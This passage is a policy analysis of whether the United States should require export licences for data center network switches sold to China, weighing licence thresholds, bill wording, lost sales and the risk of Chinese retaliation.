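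Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the existing chip controls will largely fail because AI has outgrown their hardware-centered approach. That criticism applies at least as strongly to controls on switches, because those controls depend on large training runs continuing to need fast networks.

Researchers who defend the chip controls emphasize the accelerators themselves. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could previously import. A Chinese company that bought H200s without American switches would still get most of that advantage on any job that fits on a small group of machines.

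The effects of dropping chip controls would also be hard to reverse. Suppose the United States sold China a million accelerators and relied on a shortage of switches to prevent China from networking them together. If Centec then began mass production of its 51.2-terabit chip, Chinese companies could connect those accelerators. Restoring the chip controls would stop new sales but would not disable the accelerators already sold. If the United States instead kept chip controls that turned out to be unnecessary, American companies would lose sales, but they could recover at least some of them later.

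American enforcement already has to deal with controlled chips that are in use without a licence. BIS's guidance of May 2026 did not require data centers to stop using such chips, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. The House committee cites reports that DeepSeek was using several thousand banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The export ban has no further effect on those chips unless their owner needs parts or repairs from abroad.

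Chinese companies can also use accelerators in other countries. The committee cites a report that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. A licence requirement for switches shipped to China would not affect that site. BIS would have to apply that requirement in third countries too, as its November 2026 rule does for accelerators.

A final objection is that new restrictions encourage China to replace American technology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this argument about additional controls on computing hardware in general. The argument is probably stronger for switches than for accelerators, because Chinese companies already have usable switch chips, and Centec mainly lacks large orders.

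### Switch licences as a supplement

In December 2024 the United States extended its chip controls to a component by restricting sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains. Like a control on switches, this hampers Chinese accelerators that the United States cannot restrict directly. But high-bandwidth memory is a better target than switch chips because it goes mostly into accelerators and similar processors, and because China's main memory maker had not reached mass production of it by April 2026, according to the House committee.

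Better networking seems to be part of what China gains from American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists cluster-scale networking among the H200's advantages over Huawei's accelerators. A control that reduced this advantage could therefore matter even if it did not stop anyone from building a cluster.

The Commerce Department may have considered something similar in early 2026, when it drafted worldwide export rules for large AI clusters. The draft covered accelerators "and networking hardware", according to 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change*, a repost of a trade press article. That phrase might refer to separate switches or only to those inside server racks. The requirements would have depended on the number of GPUs. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*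 reports that buyers of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300s would have had a quick review, larger buyers might have had to accept inspections, and clusters of about 200,000 would have faced the strictest terms. The department later withdrew the draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

Three bills in Congress might cover switch chips by accident. The AI OVERWATCH Act (2025) would require a license to send certain data center chips to China and five other countries. One of its tests applies to any chip with at least one "digital processing unit" and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second. The GAIN AI Act (2025) and Senate bill S. 4456 use the same numbers.

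Tomahawk 6 moves 25,600 gigabytes per second counting both directions, 23 times that limit. The AI OVERWATCH Act does not define "digital processing unit", and a switch chip contains a lot of digital circuitry for processing packets. Read literally, the bill could therefore require a licence for any data center switch chip with a capacity above 4.4 terabits per second, and for the switches that contain it. An 800-gigabit adapter would fall well below the limit. Nothing in the text suggests that the sponsors had switches in mind, so BIS would probably interpret the term more narrowly. A one-line definition would settle whether the term covers switch chips.

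The House committee endorses the AI OVERWATCH Act, but none of its own eight recommendations mentions switches or adapters. They concern chipmaking tools, accelerators, cloud access, chip factories, smuggling, the copying of American models, and penalties.

BIS could also limit networks through the licences it grants for accelerators, without licensing switches. Its January 2026 rule for the H200 already requires customer screening, controls on remote access and independent testing. A further condition could limit how many H200s a buyer connects in one cluster. This would not affect ordinary switch buyers and would cover many chips, since the committee cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach Chinese companies. However, it would not apply to Chinese accelerators, and compliance would be hard to check. Visits to data centers would probably be no easier than visits to sites that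 use controlled chipmaking equipment. American officials need China's permission for those visits, which can take months to get, and Chinese security personnel escort the officials.

### How a threshold would treat an ordinary cloud provider

A licence rule for switches needs a threshold, and the simplest is the capacity of each switch. That threshold could be set using an approach the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed for AI chips in a letter to the Commerce Department. Under its "rolling technical threshold", American companies could sell China only chips slightly better than the best China can make itself in volume. The letter also proposes a limit on China's total computing power.

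For switches, this idea would set the threshold at or just above 25.6 terabits per second, the capacity of Centec's best volume product. Sales of 51.2- and 102.4-terabit switches would need a licence. American companies would lose few sales to Centec, because they could still compete with everything it makes. But the effect on China would also be small, because builders could buy more of the slower switches, raising the cost of a cluster by the same few percent as using Centec's chips.

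A total for each buyer would be harder to avoid. In a full fat tree, the switching capacity per accelerator depends only on the number of layers, L, and the bandwidth of each accelerator's connection, B. For N accelerators, the total is

C = (2L − 1) × N × B.

A cluster of 8,192 accelerators, each connected at 800 gigabits per second, needs about 19,700 terabits per second of switching capacity (3 × 8,192 × 0.8) in a network with two layers of switches. Using smaller switches would not reduce this total, and would increase it if the network then needed a third layer.

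An ordinary cloud provider also needs a lot of switching capacity. Suppose one has 100,000 servers, no accelerators and a 100-gigabit connection to each server. Ordinary servers rarely all send at once, so assume the provider saves money by giving its leaf switches only a third as much bandwidth up to the next layer as down to the servers. The leaf switches then need about 13,300 terabits per second of capacity, and two further layers need another 10,000. The total of 23,300 terabits per second is more than the AI cluster needs.

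A threshold low enough to cover the AI cluster would therefore also cover a cloud provider with about 84,000 ordinary servers. Covering smaller AI clusters would mean covering even smaller groups of ordinary servers. Stanford's 792-GPU Marin cluster, for example, would need about 950 terabits per second at 400 gigabits per GPU, about as much as 4,000 ordinary servers.

BIS could avoid most of this problem by counting the accelerators that the switches will connect. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers already uses a limit of 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. An exporter would need a licence for switches only if it knew they would connect accelerators totalling more than this limit. BIS could come close to such a rule by adding the main telecommunications entry, 5A991, to the list of products that need a licence for use in Chinese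 supercomputers.

| When a switch sale needs a licence | Cluster of 8,192 H100s | Ordinary cloud with 100,000 servers | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch exceeds 25.6 Tb/s | only if it buys faster switches | only if it buys faster switches | buy more small switches |
| The buyer's total exceeds 10,000 Tb/s | yes | yes | divide orders among several buyers |
| The switches will connect over 12 million TPP | yes | no | lie about their purpose, or move them later |

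The accelerator test burdens the ordinary provider least, but it relies on the buyer's honesty. The same provider's ordinary network would need about 456 switches of 51.2 terabits each. If the provider secretly added 2,000 H100s with 400-gigabit connections, it would need about 47 more. An order a tenth larger than its ordinary servers required would give the exporter little reason to be suspicious.

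*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concludes that interconnect bandwidth is useful for secondary checks under international limits on training, but too complex and variable to be the main trigger. In export control, an unusually large switch order could likewise prompt BIS to ask what accelerators the buyer has, even if the order did not require a licence.

### Lost sales and retaliation

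The direct cost to American companies would probably be modest if the rule covered only AI clusters. Suppose China installed a million accelerators a year, each with a 400-gigabit connection. That number is generous, since the House committee cites 400,000 H200s and an American estimate of at most 200,000 advanced chips from Huawei in 2025. By the formula above, the clusters would need 1.2 million terabits per second of switching capacity with two layers or 2 million with three. At $40,000 per Tomahawk 6 switch, this capacity would cost about $470 million to $780 million a year. American companies would lose less than that, because Huawei and Centec already supply some of the switches and contract manufacturers keep part of the price.

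Covering ordinary data center switches as well would roughly double the figure, if China splits its spending between the two kinds much as the rest of the world does. Broadcom's accounts give a very high upper limit on its own exposure. In fiscal 2025 it received $11.2 billion from customers in China, including Hong Kong, or 17 percent of its total revenue of $63.9 billion (the sum of the quarterly figures it reported). The China figure covers all of Broadcom's products, including some that are re-exported inside finished goods. It leaves out chips that Broadcom sells to manufacturers elsewhere whose switches end up in China.

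Industry groups have said little publicly about switch licences, but their objections to chip controls suggest how they would respond. When the Biden administration proposed worldwide licensing of AI chips, ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) called the plan overdesigned and underinformed. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that limits on American sales would push countries such as Brazil and India toward other suppliers. Switch makers could make the same argument with better evidence, since Chinese alternatives are already on sale.

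Retaliation could do more harm than the lost sales. The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026) reports that China announced several countermeasures in August 2026, the day after Reuters reported the planned American ban on new Chinese transceivers. China began to review exports of drones and drone parts to the United States case by case, and it barred an American testing company from doing business in China because the company worked with the FCC. China presented these steps as a response to earlier American restrictions, so they show how it tends to retaliate but don't establish that it was reacting to the transceiver plan. Morales reports that the Chinese embassy also promised "necessary measures" against any action that harmed China's interests.

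China's control of minerals has changed American export policy. The United States suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes China's mineral controls as a response to broad American restrictions on advanced computing. China could even more easily portray a new rule that affected ordinary data centers as an attack on its whole economy.

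Nvidia would be an obvious target because of the conditions on its purchase of Mellanox. The Chinese regulator made a preliminary finding against Nvidia over degraded products that the company supplied to comply with American export controls, according to a summary of Nvidia's annual report by Game Industry Library (2026).

Cutting off transceivers would do the most damage to American AI companies. Two network equipment vendors quoted in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* said that losing Chinese transceivers could derail data center construction. They were discussing an American import ban, but a Chinese export ban would have much the same effect. Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) finds that the capacity to assemble and test transceivers would be hardest to replace, since most of the best lasers already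 come from outside China.

A transceiver ban would be expensive for China too. Innolight earned about 62 percent of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly 12 billion yuan ($1.7 billion), The Next Web reports. At that rate, its annual US revenue would be about nine times the highest estimate above for AI switch sales to China. China would therefore probably start with minerals, regulatory cases or measures against individual companies, and keep the ban in reserve.

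Fear of retaliation may also weaken enforcement. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. If officials hesitate to risk a dispute over AI chips, they may be even less willing to risk one over switches, which China can replace more easily.
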